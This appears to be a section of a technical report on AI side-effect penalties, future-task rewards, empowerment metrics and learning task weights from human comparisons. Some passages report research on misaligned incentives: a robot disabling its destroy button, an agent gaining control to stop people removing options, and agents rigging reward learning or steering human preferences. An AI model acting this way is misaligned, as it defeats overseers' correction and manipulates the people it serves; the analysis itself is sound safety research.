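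If an impact measure gives worthless options too much weight, an agent may become too cautious and then too careless. A robot penalised for disturbing convection currents will hesitate to cross a room. The designer will probably lower β until the robot moves, but that also protects the vase less. In the chemical plant, weighting the wrong options causes harm directly, because the system releases toxic waste to avoid releasing harmless oxygen.

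Giving worthless options too much weight can also lead an agent to interfere with people if the measure doesn't filter out options that would disappear anyway. In a comment added to the AXRP interview, Krakovna warns that such an agent might try to gain control of its environment to keep it stable and stop people from eliminating options. The more worthless options the list protects, the more everyday activities the agent has a reason to prevent.

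Giving too little weight to rare but vital options is a harder mistake to notice. Suppose a designer sets weights by how often people use things. An office uses its coffee machine every day and its defibrillator once in ten years, so the coffee machine gets about 3,650 times as much weight. If one use of the defibrillator is worth a million cups of coffee, the defibrillator should instead get about 274 times the weight of the coffee machine, which means the designer's ratio is off by a factor of a million.

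A robot using these weights would stack boxes in front of the defibrillator to keep the way to the coffee machine clear. People might not notice the mistake for years, because they could still do everything they tried to do, and a trial lasting a few weeks would probably miss it too. Krakovna's worry about a false sense of security applies here, because designers might trust a measure that seems to work but doesn't cover some important cases, and leave out other safeguards that would have helped more.

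The weights can also preserve options that people would be better off without. Suppose a robot is tidying a room where some pills lie within a toddler's reach. If every state counts as a future task, the states in which the toddler has swallowed the pills have some weight. Locking the pills away makes those states harder to reach, so the measure penalizes the robot for doing it. Giving those states a weight of zero removes the penalty but doesn't give the robot a reason to lock the pills away. That would take a negative weight, which the measure doesn't allow.

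The designer could add a desirable task that requires the pills to be out of reach, such as letting the child play alone. Putting the pills away would then earn the robot more reward if there were no filter against interference, because the new task would take fewer steps. But the filter caps the robot's score at that of the reference agent, which would still have to put the pills away, so the robot would gain nothing. Removing the filter would solve this problem but bring back the incentive to take the sushi.

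Lindner and colleagues give a larger example of a lost benefit. If an agent discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while doing its other work, it should use that method, but an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so. Impact penalties are based on the assumption that the environment is already arranged to suit people. That may be roughly true of a living room, but not of an atmosphere with too much carbon dioxide. Lindner and colleagues accept that very good surprises may be unlikely, but think designers should still account for them.

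Penalising only losses would help a little. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses such a penalty, which averages the negative changes across several value functions and compares each action with doing nothing for one step. An agent with this penalty would not be penalised for an improvement unless it lowered some other value function. But the agent would not be rewarded for the improvement either, so it would remove carbon dioxide only if its own task gave it a reason to. Counting only losses would also bring back the off-switch problem.

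A designer can use the value functions in the general penalty formula to distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues point out that these functions then have to be accurate across all possible states, which brings back the original difficulty of writing a correct reward function. They leave open how to specify the value functions.

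## Whose future tasks count

How achievable a task is depends on who attempts it, so each value function in an impact penalty has to be defined for a particular agent or person. Future-task rewards and attainable utility preservation (AUP) both depend on what the agent itself could still achieve. But an agent can often do things that people can't, and vice versa.

Suppose a robot moves the mugs from a kitchen counter to a high shelf. Before the move, either the robot or its owner could fetch a mug in three steps. Afterward, the robot needs five steps and the owner can't reach the mugs at all. With γ at 0.9, the robot's score for the task falls from 0.73 to 0.59, while the owner's falls from 0.73 to 0. A penalty based on the robot's abilities is therefore about a fifth of one based on the owner's. It can even be zero when the robot blocks tasks it could never do itself. For example, a robot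 on wheels already scores 0 for every task upstairs, so it loses none of them by piling heavy boxes on the stairs.

The agent's own abilities are the right ones to use if people will ask it to do the later tasks. Krakovna and colleagues had this case in mind in 2020. An owner with the robot at hand can ask it for a mug, but she can't once it has broken down, and she may not want to ask every time.

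### Value functions for other people

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues let the value functions belong to whoever acts next, and they built a gridworld where this makes a difference. An agent picks up a key, collects a package from a mail room and leaves the key in Room 1, Room 2 or the common area. Five other agents will need the key later. The first agent can enter every room, but only two of the others can enter Room 1 and only four can enter Room 2. All five can enter the common area. The first agent loses 1 point for each step and earns α₂ times the share of the others who can get to the key.

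When α₂ was 1, the agent left the key in Room 1, the closest place. It chose Room 2 when α₂ was 5 and the common area when α₂ was 25. For the agent itself, the three places differ only in distance. One other agent can't enter Room 2, and leaving the key where that agent can reach it adds a fifth of α₂ to the reward. The first agent therefore makes the longer trip to the common area only if the extra steps reduce the reward by less than that amount.

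If the acting agent knows which value functions belong to whom, its extra reward at the end of the task is

γ · Σᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vᵢⱼ(s)

Here Vᵢⱼ is a possible value function for agent i, and P(Vᵢⱼ) is the probability that it is the real one. The "caring coefficient" αᵢ sets how much agent i counts, like a separate penalty strength β for each agent.

An appendix shows that if γ is 1, this formula matches the unfiltered 2020 future-task reward when every coefficient except the acting agent's own is 0. The 2020 reward therefore gives no weight to what anyone else can do.

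### What each rule does to rare tasks

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also propose replacing the average with the lowest of all the value functions, an average that counts only losses relative to the starting state, or the expected value for whichever agent is worst off. These rules differ most in how they treat tasks with very little weight in the distribution.

Suppose a robot clearing a corridor could stack boxes against the fire exit. Every task scores 0.8 at first. The stack raises most tasks to 0.82, because the corridor is clearer, but tasks that need the exit fall to 0. Those tasks have 1% of the total weight, which could mean either that each of the building's 100 people has a 1% chance of needing the exit, or that it is the only way out for one of them. The table gives the change in the robot's extra reward if it blocks the exit, with all coefficients set to 1.

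| Rule | Everyone might need the exit | One person always needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +0.012 | +0.012 |
| Losses only | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Worst case | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Worst-off agent | +0.012 | −0.8 |

Averaging lets small gains on common tasks outweigh the loss of a rare one. Counting only losses prevents this, but the penalty for losing the rare task is still small because its weight is small. The worst-case rule ignores weights, so the 1% task counts in full. The worst-off rule averages over each person's tasks before comparing people, so it protects a person with unusual needs but not a task that everyone needs only rarely.

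The worst-case rule fails if scores can't fall below 0, as in the future-task reward, and one task on the list is already impossible. The lowest score is then 0 whatever the agent does, so the rule protects nothing. If every state is a goal, the first broken egg would have this effect, as it does with a reversibility penalty.

The coefficients can also backfire under the worst-off rule, which takes the lowest product of αᵢ and agent i's expected return. Raising an agent's coefficient works as intended only when the expected returns are negative. Suppose instead that two people both have an expected return of 0.8, and the designer raises one person's coefficient from 1 to 3 to protect her better. Her product rises to 2.4, so her return doesn't affect the result unless it drops below 0.27.

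Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared the first three rules in a gridworld where an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for the other agents. Under the average rule, the agent left the doll nearer to most of the others. Under the worst-case rule, it minimised the distance for whichever agent was furthest away. Under the rule that counts only losses, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made one agent worse off. None of their experiments used the worst-off rule.

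### The cost of being considerate

The main experiments use Craft-World, a gridworld where two agents each have to build a box. Building one takes wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. Each step gives a reward of −1, which also ensures that the agent doesn't put off finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that if γ is 1, every step has a negative reward and some policy is guaranteed to finish, then the best policy is guaranteed to finish too.

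In the first experiment, the second agent arrived after the first had left. When α₂ was 0, the first agent left with the key, so the second couldn't build its box. At any higher value, the first agent returned the key. As α₂ rose towards 7, it also carried extra materials to the factory and left the key near the entrance. By then it was giving up at least as much as the second agent gained.

In the second experiment, the agents work at the same time and the second follows a fixed policy.

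| α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ is above 1/90. Letting the second agent use the key first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if α₂ is above 1. A very small coefficient was enough to prevent most of the harm here, because the harm was large and the first agent had to give up little reward to avoid it.

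Both experiments use information about the other agent: its value function when the two act in turn, and its reward function when they act at the same time. The agent in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* has to manage without such information. It learns from its own experience how well it could pursue a set of random rewards, as in AUP, and then imagines itself in the other person's position. The extra reward for an action is

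(1/N) · Σᵢ ( Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, ∅) )

where s_other is the state seen from that position, ∅ is doing nothing and N is the number of random rewards. The test is a gridworld in which a person has fallen into a vat and the agent can smash the vat to free them. In a version where the vat is out of the agent's way, an agent with only a side-effect penalty left every vat intact and never rescued the person. With the extra reward added, it rescued them in 99.8% of episodes.

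This works because an agent that enters a vat gets stuck too, so it can judge the person's situation well from its own experience. Its experience would be a poor guide to whether its owner can reach the mugs on the high shelf, because a robot that imagined standing where its owner stands would still expect to reach them.

### Empowerment

Another approach measures how much control someone has, without listing any tasks. One such measure, empowerment, is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the resulting state, or the most bits of information the actions can give about that state. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach in the time allowed.

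In the room with a vase and a tray of sand that can form 100 patterns, someone who can produce all 200 states has log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. Breaking the vase halves the number of states, which loses 1 bit. Fusing the sand leaves two states, which loses 6.6 bits. The logarithm makes the losses add up, so breaking the vase loses 1 bit whether or not the sand has fused. With equal weights on states, the loss from breaking the vase depended on whether the sand had fused. But the sand now counts 6.6 times as much as the vase, up from about twice as much.

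Krakovna and colleagues object that swapping the sushi for a vase may leave empowerment unchanged, because empowerment here depends on how many states a person can reach. Someone who can reach eight states has 3 bits of empowerment, and still has 3 bits if the agent takes away one state and adds another.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that reachability in turn misses losses of control that empowerment detects. For example, a meeting room is still reachable for a worker who can enter whenever her manager's assistant releases it, even if nothing she does affects whether that happens.

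*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) rewarded an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment. In the paper's illustration, a robot operates four doors. One is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so the robot gains from opening at most two of them. A measure of the robot's own options might have counted the small door.

They compared this assistant with one that tries to infer the person's goal. In a gridworld, heavy blocks surround a simulated person at the centre, and the assistant can move the blocks.

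| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every open cell | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had often put a block on the person's real goal, and the person waited beside it. The empowerment assistant avoided this but was slower because it cleared paths the person didn't need. In such a small grid, every cell is a plausible destination, so counting them all equally does little harm.

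Empowerment therefore still involves a distribution over goals, even when nobody writes one down. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, over a long enough horizon, increasing a version of a person's empowerment raises a lower bound on the square of their average reward. The proof explicitly assumes that every way of dividing a fixed total of reward among the states is equally likely. The guarantee is about an average over all possible people, most of whom would want nothing in particular, so it doesn't protect someone who cares about a single bucket of bathwater.

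### Measuring power by possible goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals a person could achieve instead of the states they could produce. A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which the vase is intact. In the revised version, which Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive from axioms, the power of person h is

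I_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

where C_g(s) is the discounted probability that the person achieves goal g. This comes from a model of how the person would behave, including their mistakes. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and they suggest 2, so unreliable options count for less. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is 0 bits.

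In the 2025 experiment, a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. Only the robot could fetch the key. It didn't know the person's goal, so it counted every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. It got no reward for being able to pass through the door itself.

The 2026 version requires only that every state belongs to at least one goal. The two goals "vase intact" and "vase broken" meet this condition, and fusing the sand then causes no loss. Treating each of the 200 states as a separate goal also meets it, but fusing the sand then causes a loss of 6.6 bits. The designer still has to choose between such lists of goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate set of goals could lead to "wishful thinking".

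Their axioms also prevent the measure from depending on which goal is which, so losing something precious counts the same as losing something trivial. Krakovna and colleagues' objection applies here too, because swapping one goal for another that is equally achievable leaves the person's power unchanged.

Heitzig and Potham accept this because they think human goals change and can't be identified reliably. They hypothesize that an agent can be safe and useful without knowing them. But they also suggest a compromise, which is to replace the plain sum with an expected value under beliefs about the person's goals, updated as the agent learns. In this report's notation, the sum would become Σ_g F(g) · C_g(s)^ζ. The measure could then treat the bathwater differently from a bucket of fresh water, though they haven't tested this change.

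Measuring people's power has its own drawback. It can give the robot a reason to protect itself, because people can do more with its help. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, the robot has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. For most settings it disables the destroy button, since being destroyed would permanently reduce the person's power. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use the buttons too often or the person depends too much on the robot. Heitzig and Potham suggest training the robot to assume that it might fail at any time, which would give it a reason to make people less dependent on it.

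### When people's tasks conflict

Protecting one person's options can take away another's. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to increase one user's empowerment in gridworlds where a bystander was also moving around. In 27% to 96% of the gridworlds, depending on the setting, the bystander had less empowerment than they would have had under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Yang and colleagues designed these gridworlds to expose the problem, so the rates don't estimate how common it is elsewhere. The results do show that an assistant with no reason to harm a bystander can still reduce their empowerment when its objective leaves that empowerment out.

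Once the objective includes the bystander, the agent's behavior depends on how much weight they get. In another of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' gridworlds, the shortest route to an exit crosses a garden, and its owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through. The acting agent ignores the garden if the owner's weight is 0 and walks around it if the weight is 1. If the weight is 10, the agent loses 50 by building a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too. It builds the fence because the owner's loss of 20 counts as 200, which outweighs the loss from the fence and the third agent's extra steps.

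The result depends on measuring the owner's loss of 20 on the same scale as everyone else's steps. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that agents may measure reward on very different scales, and that coefficients to correct for this may be hard to find. Heitzig and Potham point out that scores between 0 and 1 prevent anyone from dominating by having enormous values. But such scores also make losing a garden count the same as losing a parking space.

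A single task distribution F can hide the same choice. If a designer pools everyone's tasks and weights each task equally, a person who lists 40 tasks gets four times the influence of someone who lists 10. Giving each person the same total weight would prevent this, but it would also give a visitor as much influence as a resident.

An agent can avoid adding people's losses together by using the lowest score across people. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, people ask an agent for water, and the agent scores each action by the worst outcome it could no longer rule out after taking it. Poisoning someone scores 0, missing a deadline scores 0.2 and causing no harm scores 1. When an action affects several people, the lowest score counts. The agent may not choose an action that scores below 0.5 if a better one is available. Suppose the water is poisoned and a request expires in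 two steps. If the agent does its own task first, it will be too late to replace the water and serve the person, so doing that scores 0.2. The agent is only allowed to replace the water immediately, however much reward it would get from its own task.

This rule gives less guidance when the agent can't serve everyone. If two requests expire at the next step and the agent can serve only one, the lowest score is 0.2 whether it serves one person or neither, so the choice depends on the agent's own reward.

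Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that counts everyone but gives most weight to those with least:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · I_h(s))

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the measure favours them. In 2025 they chose ξ = 1, so that no increase in one person's power could justify taking away another person's last choice between two options. But increases in several people's power can still justify it. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, so the sum is 1.5. If the agent reduces one person to 0 bits and raises the other two to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1.25 and P goes up.

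According to the 2026 paper, if everyone starts with 1 bit of power, a person's last choice is safe against gains to k other people when k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting that choice in a town with 10,000 other people would require a ξ of about 13.3. A person with 1 bit would then count about 10,000 times as much as a person with 2 bits.

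## Estimating the task distribution from human judgements

The published proposals for learning the task distribution F from people are brief. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues suggested "learning the task distribution through human feedback methods", citing the method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In 2021, on the AXRP podcast, Krakovna suggested weighting tasks by their likelihood or their importance to people. Neither proposal explains how to turn people's answers into weights.

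The 2020 proposal seems to have no published implementation. Researchers have tested methods that ask people about side effects more directly. For example, *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports reducing side effects in four simulated domains, but it learns a reward for avoiding side effects, not weights on future tasks. The untested sketch below shows how the 2020 proposal could work, using invented percentages.

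### From comparisons to weights

In the method of Christiano and colleagues, people watch two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. A neural network learns to predict a reward for each moment, on the assumption that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) is the total predicted reward in clip A. If the two totals are equal, people should choose A half the time. If A's total is higher by 2, they should choose it 88% of the time. The network adjusts its predictions to fit the answers, and the agent learns to earn the predicted reward. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough to teach agents most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks in the experiments.

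The future-task reward makes the learning problem much smaller because most of the formula is already known. Let wᵢ = β · F(i), the penalty strength multiplied by the weight of task i. For two states A and B in which the agent might finish its current task, the difference in reward is

r(A) − r(B) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (V*ᵢ(A) − V*ᵢ(B))

The agent can estimate the achievabilities V*ᵢ from its model of the environment, so only the weights are unknown. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a set of weights explains people's answers, is then a concave function of the weights, so a simple search that keeps improving the fit can't get stuck on weights that fit worse than the best ones. β is the sum of the weights found, and F(i) is wᵢ/β.

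Take the vase and the tray of sand again, with weight w_vase on keeping the vase intact and a total weight w_sand shared equally among the 100 sand patterns, 99 of which are lost if the sand fuses. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the undisturbed room to one with fused sand, and that 88% prefer fused sand to a broken vase. Solving the choice formula for the weights gives

- 0.99 · w_sand = ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405, so w_sand is about 0.41
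- w_vase − 0.99 · w_sand = ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99, so w_vase is about 2.40.

The vase's share of the total is 2.40/2.81, or about 0.85. With that share, a robot making a glass panel from the sand would also spare the vase at any β between about 0.12 and 6.9. With equal weights on all 200 states, no β had that effect.

The designer can check the formula with a comparison left out of the fit. The two weights predict that 92% of people will prefer the undisturbed room to one with a broken vase. If only 75% do, then either the list of tasks is wrong or people don't add up losses the way the formula assumes.

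The answers can also show that the list of goals was badly chosen. If the designer had used all 200 single states as goals, no set of weights could explain why 88% of people prefer fused sand to a broken vase, because fusing the sand would destroy 99% of the total weight on average, whatever the weights were.

Human error has little effect on the result. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make some mistakes even when one clip is far better. Correcting for this raises the vase's share only from 0.85 to 0.86. Sampling error matters more. If 100 people answer each question, the true figure for the sand could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%, which puts the vase's share between 0.77 and 1. That whole range is still well above the share of about 0.09 that the robot making the panel needed. The contractors in the 2017 experiments took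 three to five seconds per comparison, so 200 answers would take ten to seventeen minutes.

### What people judge when they compare

The calculation assumes that people judge a room by what they can still do in it, but they may judge only what they see the robot do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, distinguish several models of how people choose between clips. In the most common one, they compare partial return, the reward earned during the clip. In another, they compare the change in expected return:

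reward during the clip + V*(end) − V*(start)

where V* is the value of a state to someone who acts as well as possible from then on. In one of their examples, a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching a marker. The clip in which it collects more points can be the one that leaves it worse placed to reach the marker.

Lost options appear only in V*(end), so people who judge by partial return would give almost no information about future tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier research in which the model that includes V* fitted people's choices better. A designer can also isolate V*(end) by choosing pairs of clips that start in the same state and show the robot doing its current task equally well, so that only the difference between the two end values remains.

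Showing people two still pictures of the finished room would have the same effect. Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare clips nearly as fast as single states, and that the clip comparisons were much more helpful. A clip in which someone later tries to put flowers in the vase might work better than a picture of the pieces, because it would show the lost task.

The wording and layout of the questions also affect people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices follow a particular model without changing what they wanted. Showing people the relevant totals and training them both worked well. Changing only the question had significant effects in some settings but not others. When people had to apply their training in a new environment, it had no detectable effect on their choices for one of the two models, possibly because the procedure was too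 tiring. Two designers who worded the question differently could therefore get different weights from the same people.

The estimate must also use the achievabilities of the person who would do the task, not the robot's. In the earlier example, the robot puts the mugs on a high shelf, where it can still reach them but their owner can't. Suppose people's preference for the mugs on the counter implies a difference of 2. The shelf lowers the owner's achievability for fetching a mug by 0.73, so the weight on that task is 2/0.73, or about 2.7. It lowers the robot's achievability by only 0.14, so fitting the same answers with the robot's abilities gives a weight of about 14. The robot would then treat smashing the mugs as about five times as bad as people do.

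### What comparisons cannot reveal

If a task is equally achievable in both states of every pair, its weight cancels out of every comparison. Thousands of answers about vases and sand can't be used to estimate the weight of using a defibrillator if no pair includes a state where the defibrillator is blocked.

Christiano and colleagues took their clips from the agent's own behavior and picked the pairs on which several copies of the network disagreed most. Choosing pairs this way made performance worse in some of their tasks, and it can't help if the agent has never blocked the defibrillator, because no clip would show it. A designer with a simulator could instead build an end state for every task on the list that blocks that task and as little else as possible, though tasks missing from the list would still have no weight.

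We also cannot estimate separate weights for tasks that are always lost together in the examples people judge. A smashed vase can hold neither flowers nor water, so comparisons with smashed vases reveal only the combined weight of the two tasks. The separate weights matter if the robot cracks a vase so that it leaks but can still hold dried flowers.

Comparisons also can't separate how likely a task is from how much it matters, because each fitted weight is the product of the two, multiplied by β. Suppose seating twelve people at the dining table gets the same fitted weight as making toast, although a dinner for twelve has only a 1% chance of happening. If the owner then announces such a dinner, the weight on seating twelve should rise a hundredfold, but a designer can't tell this from the fitted weights. To update the weights as plans change, the designer has to ask separately how likely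 each task is.

β has the same difficulty. If people answered less consistently, every weight would shrink by the same factor and F would stay the same. The fitted β therefore reflects how decisive people are, as well as how much they value future tasks compared with the current one. To measure it in units of the current task's reward, the designer needs pairs that trade one against the other, such as a finished glass panel beside a broken vase against no panel and an intact vase. Alternatively, the designer can keep only F and set β by the 2020 rule, as the highest value at which the agent still does its job.

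Economists have studied almost the same problem. David Kreps, in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), considered people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Someone booking a restaurant may want both fish and chicken on the menu, even though she will order only one, because she doesn't yet know which she will prefer. Kreps assumed that adding an item never makes a menu worse, together with a further consistency condition. He proved that people who satisfy these conditions choose between menus as if they were maximising

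Σᵢ max Uᵢ(x), with the maximum taken over the items x on the menu

where each i is a taste they might turn out to have. V*ᵢ(s) is also a maximum, taken over everything an agent could do from state s. The future-task reward therefore has the same form, with the state of the room as the menu and future tasks as future tastes.

Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini extended the theory to menus of lotteries in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001). They showed that a complete set of choices between these menus determines which future tastes a person allows for. In principle, comparisons could therefore reveal the tasks as well as their weights, though no one could answer enough of them. But even a complete set doesn't separate the probability of a taste from its intensity, so the problem with the dinner table doesn't come from the logistic formula or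 a shortage of data.

Their theory also covers people who prefer fewer options, such as a dieter who wants no dessert on the menu, by giving some tastes a negative weight. F doesn't allow negative weights, so no fit could capture people's preference for keeping the pills out of the toddler's reach.

### Is this ordinary value learning?

If people have to judge which outcomes are better, a designer could use their answers to learn a reward function for the whole room and leave out future tasks. This objection is formally correct, because the weighted sum of achievabilities is a reward function and fitting its weights to human choices is a form of value learning. Restricting the reward to this weighted sum doesn't necessarily reduce the number of answers needed, since a reward with one number for an intact vase and another for loose sand would also have only two unknowns.

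The restricted form adds knowledge of how the environment works. Suppose people have only ever seen the vase whole or smashed, and the robot locks it in a cupboard and loses the key. A reward for intact vases stays the same, but the future-task reward falls because the flower task is now unachievable, even though nobody has ever judged a locked cupboard. The future-task reward also falls less when damage can be repaired. If a smashed vase can be mended in three steps and γ is 0.9, the loss is 27% of the vase's weight instead of all of it. Both results depend on accurate estimates of achievability, and the network agents in the 2020 experiments still caused side effects because their estimates were rough.

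Restricting the form of the reward also rules out one kind of mistake. People comparing two pictures of the sushi restaurant might well prefer the one with a full plate, and an agent that learned an unrestricted reward from them could start taking sushi away from customers. The future-task reward filters out tasks that would disappear anyway, so in a deterministic environment it gives an agent without a current task no reason to interfere, whatever F is. Errors in the learned weights can't change that, though they can still make the agent protect the wrong things.

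Krakovna's suggestion on AXRP that a separate penalty might be easier to inspect also applies to a learned F, because people could read its list of tasks and weights. A caretaker who saw 30% of the weight on the coffee machine and 0.01% on the defibrillator would notice the error, which would be hard to find inside a large neural network. But people can read such a list only if it is short and its tasks have plain descriptions. Nobody could check 200 single states, let alone the billions of states in a game like SafeLife.

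The 2020 paper is more cautious about human feedback than its list of future work suggests. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how well an agent can learn to avoid side effects from human oversight alone. They expect this to depend on how varied the supervised situations are and how well the agent generalises from them. They think an auxiliary reward that doesn't depend on oversight should be more robust, and could serve as a prior, or starting assumption, that human feedback then corrects.

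The designer could add a prior to the learned weights by starting every task on the list at 0.5 and penalizing the fit for moving a weight away from that value. After many answers about the vase and the sand, their weights settle near 2.40 and 0.41. The defibrillator task, which no comparison involved, stays at 0.5, about 15% of the total weight. Without the prior, any weight on that task, including zero, would fit the answers equally well. A prior also keeps the weights finite when people are unanimous. If all 100 people prefer the intact vase, the choice formula alone fits best with an infinite weight.

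The prior determines how well the agent protects tasks people were never asked about, and someone still has to choose it. Even so, combining the prior with human feedback seems better than using either alone. Feedback corrects the prior's equal weights where people have opinions, and the prior keeps the agent from assuming that people don't care about tasks they haven't judged.

### What people take for granted

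The defibrillator may get too little weight even if people do see it blocked. A person watching a robot tidy an office will notice a smashed vase but might not notice boxes in front of a cabinet on the wall. Suppose that only 10% notice, that these people prefer the clear cabinet strongly enough to imply a weight of 4, and that everyone else chooses at random. The clear cabinet then wins

0.1 × 0.982 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.548

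or about 55% of the comparisons. The fit turns this into a weight of 0.19, about a twentieth of the right value and less than half the weight of the sand. Asking more people wouldn't help, since it would only make the estimate of 0.19 more precise. The 10% correction for random answers wouldn't help much either, because here 90% of the answers are random, and only for this one object.

One remedy is to tell people what has changed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people followed a model closely when they could see the quantities it uses, but they describe this as unrealistic because it requires knowing the reward function in advance. This is less of a problem for future tasks, because the agent can work out which tasks have become harder without knowing how much anyone values them. The screen could show "defibrillator: two steps away before, out of reach now", and the person could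 judge how much that matters. This would need testing, because a long list of harmless changes might hide the important one just as well as the boxes did.

Drawing attention to a loss might also lead people to exaggerate how much it matters to them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm they approved of. Someone who knows that her answers control a safety penalty may claim to care about every scratch. If she exaggerates everything equally, only β changes, but if she exaggerates what she thinks a careful person should care about, F changes too.

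### When the agent can influence the answers

So far, people have given their answers before the agent starts work. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training improved performance and stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. But if the agent's reward depends on answers people haven't given yet, the agent can gain by influencing them.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 if the goal is to be a banker, and being a doctor brings a reward of 1 if the goal is to be a doctor. Whether the child learns anything depends on what the parents would say.

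| What the child knows in advance | Kind of learning | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer | Uninfluenceable | None, because the answer is already a fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Can change the answer but not the odds |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | Decides the answer |

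In the last case, the child asks the mother because her answer is worth more. A household robot could do the same. Suppose one resident's answers would give the vase 90% of the weight and another's would give it 10%. A robot that knows this and wants to take the short route will ask the second resident, because the penalty for breaking the vase is then 0.1β instead of 0.9β.

Keeping the odds of each reward fixed isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black, and it will be rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable, but the agent reverses the reward because losing on purpose is much easier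 than winning. Only an uninfluenceable process, in which the reward depends on facts outside the agent's control, rules this out.

The formula for future-task rewards also gives the agent an incentive to change which tasks people expect to want. In the earlier example with the flowers, the lamp and the door, equal weights gave an average score of 0.690. If the agent persuades everyone that they will only ever want the lamp, it earns 0.81 without protecting anything. The filter doesn't prevent this, because the lamp is just as easy to reach in the baseline.

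Writing the same measure as a penalty for lost achievability removes this incentive. If the agent has destroyed nothing, the penalty is zero no matter what people want. The reward and the penalty are therefore equivalent only if the agent can't influence F. Even with the penalty, the agent can gain by persuading people not to care about what its task will damage.

The simplest way to stop the agent from influencing people's answers is to collect them in advance and then fix F, but people's preferences may change afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) calls the result of optimising someone's initial preferences "reward lock-in". If a household took up baking after the survey, its robot would go on protecting the vase and treating the oven as unimportant. Surveying people again may not solve this, because an agent that has kept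 their preferences from changing will get the same answers.

Always using current preferences has the opposite fault. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them gets a higher total by converting him if it has at least three steps. Similarly, a robot that updates F every month could keep the vase in a cupboard until its owner stopped thinking about flowers, and then break it with little penalty.

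Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences should count and find that all of them either allow undesirable influence or make the system too cautious. Some resemble impact measures with a do-nothing baseline, because they define influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. A designer could likewise use the weights people would have had if the robot had never acted. This would allow for natural changes, such as taking up baking, but nobody can survey people in a world that didn't happen. It would also ignore anything worthwhile that people learned from the robot.

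The most cautious of the eight lets the system act only if the result would be at least as good as inaction under every preference the person could come to have. Suppose a glass panel is worth 1, β is 2, and the owner of the vase and the sand might end up giving the vase either 10% or 90% of the weight. Making the panel carefully is worth 1 − 2 × 0.099 = 0.80 if the vase has 90% of the weight, but 1 − 2 × 0.891 = −0.78 if it has 10%. The robot would therefore have to leave the sand alone, even if the owner had just asked for the panel.

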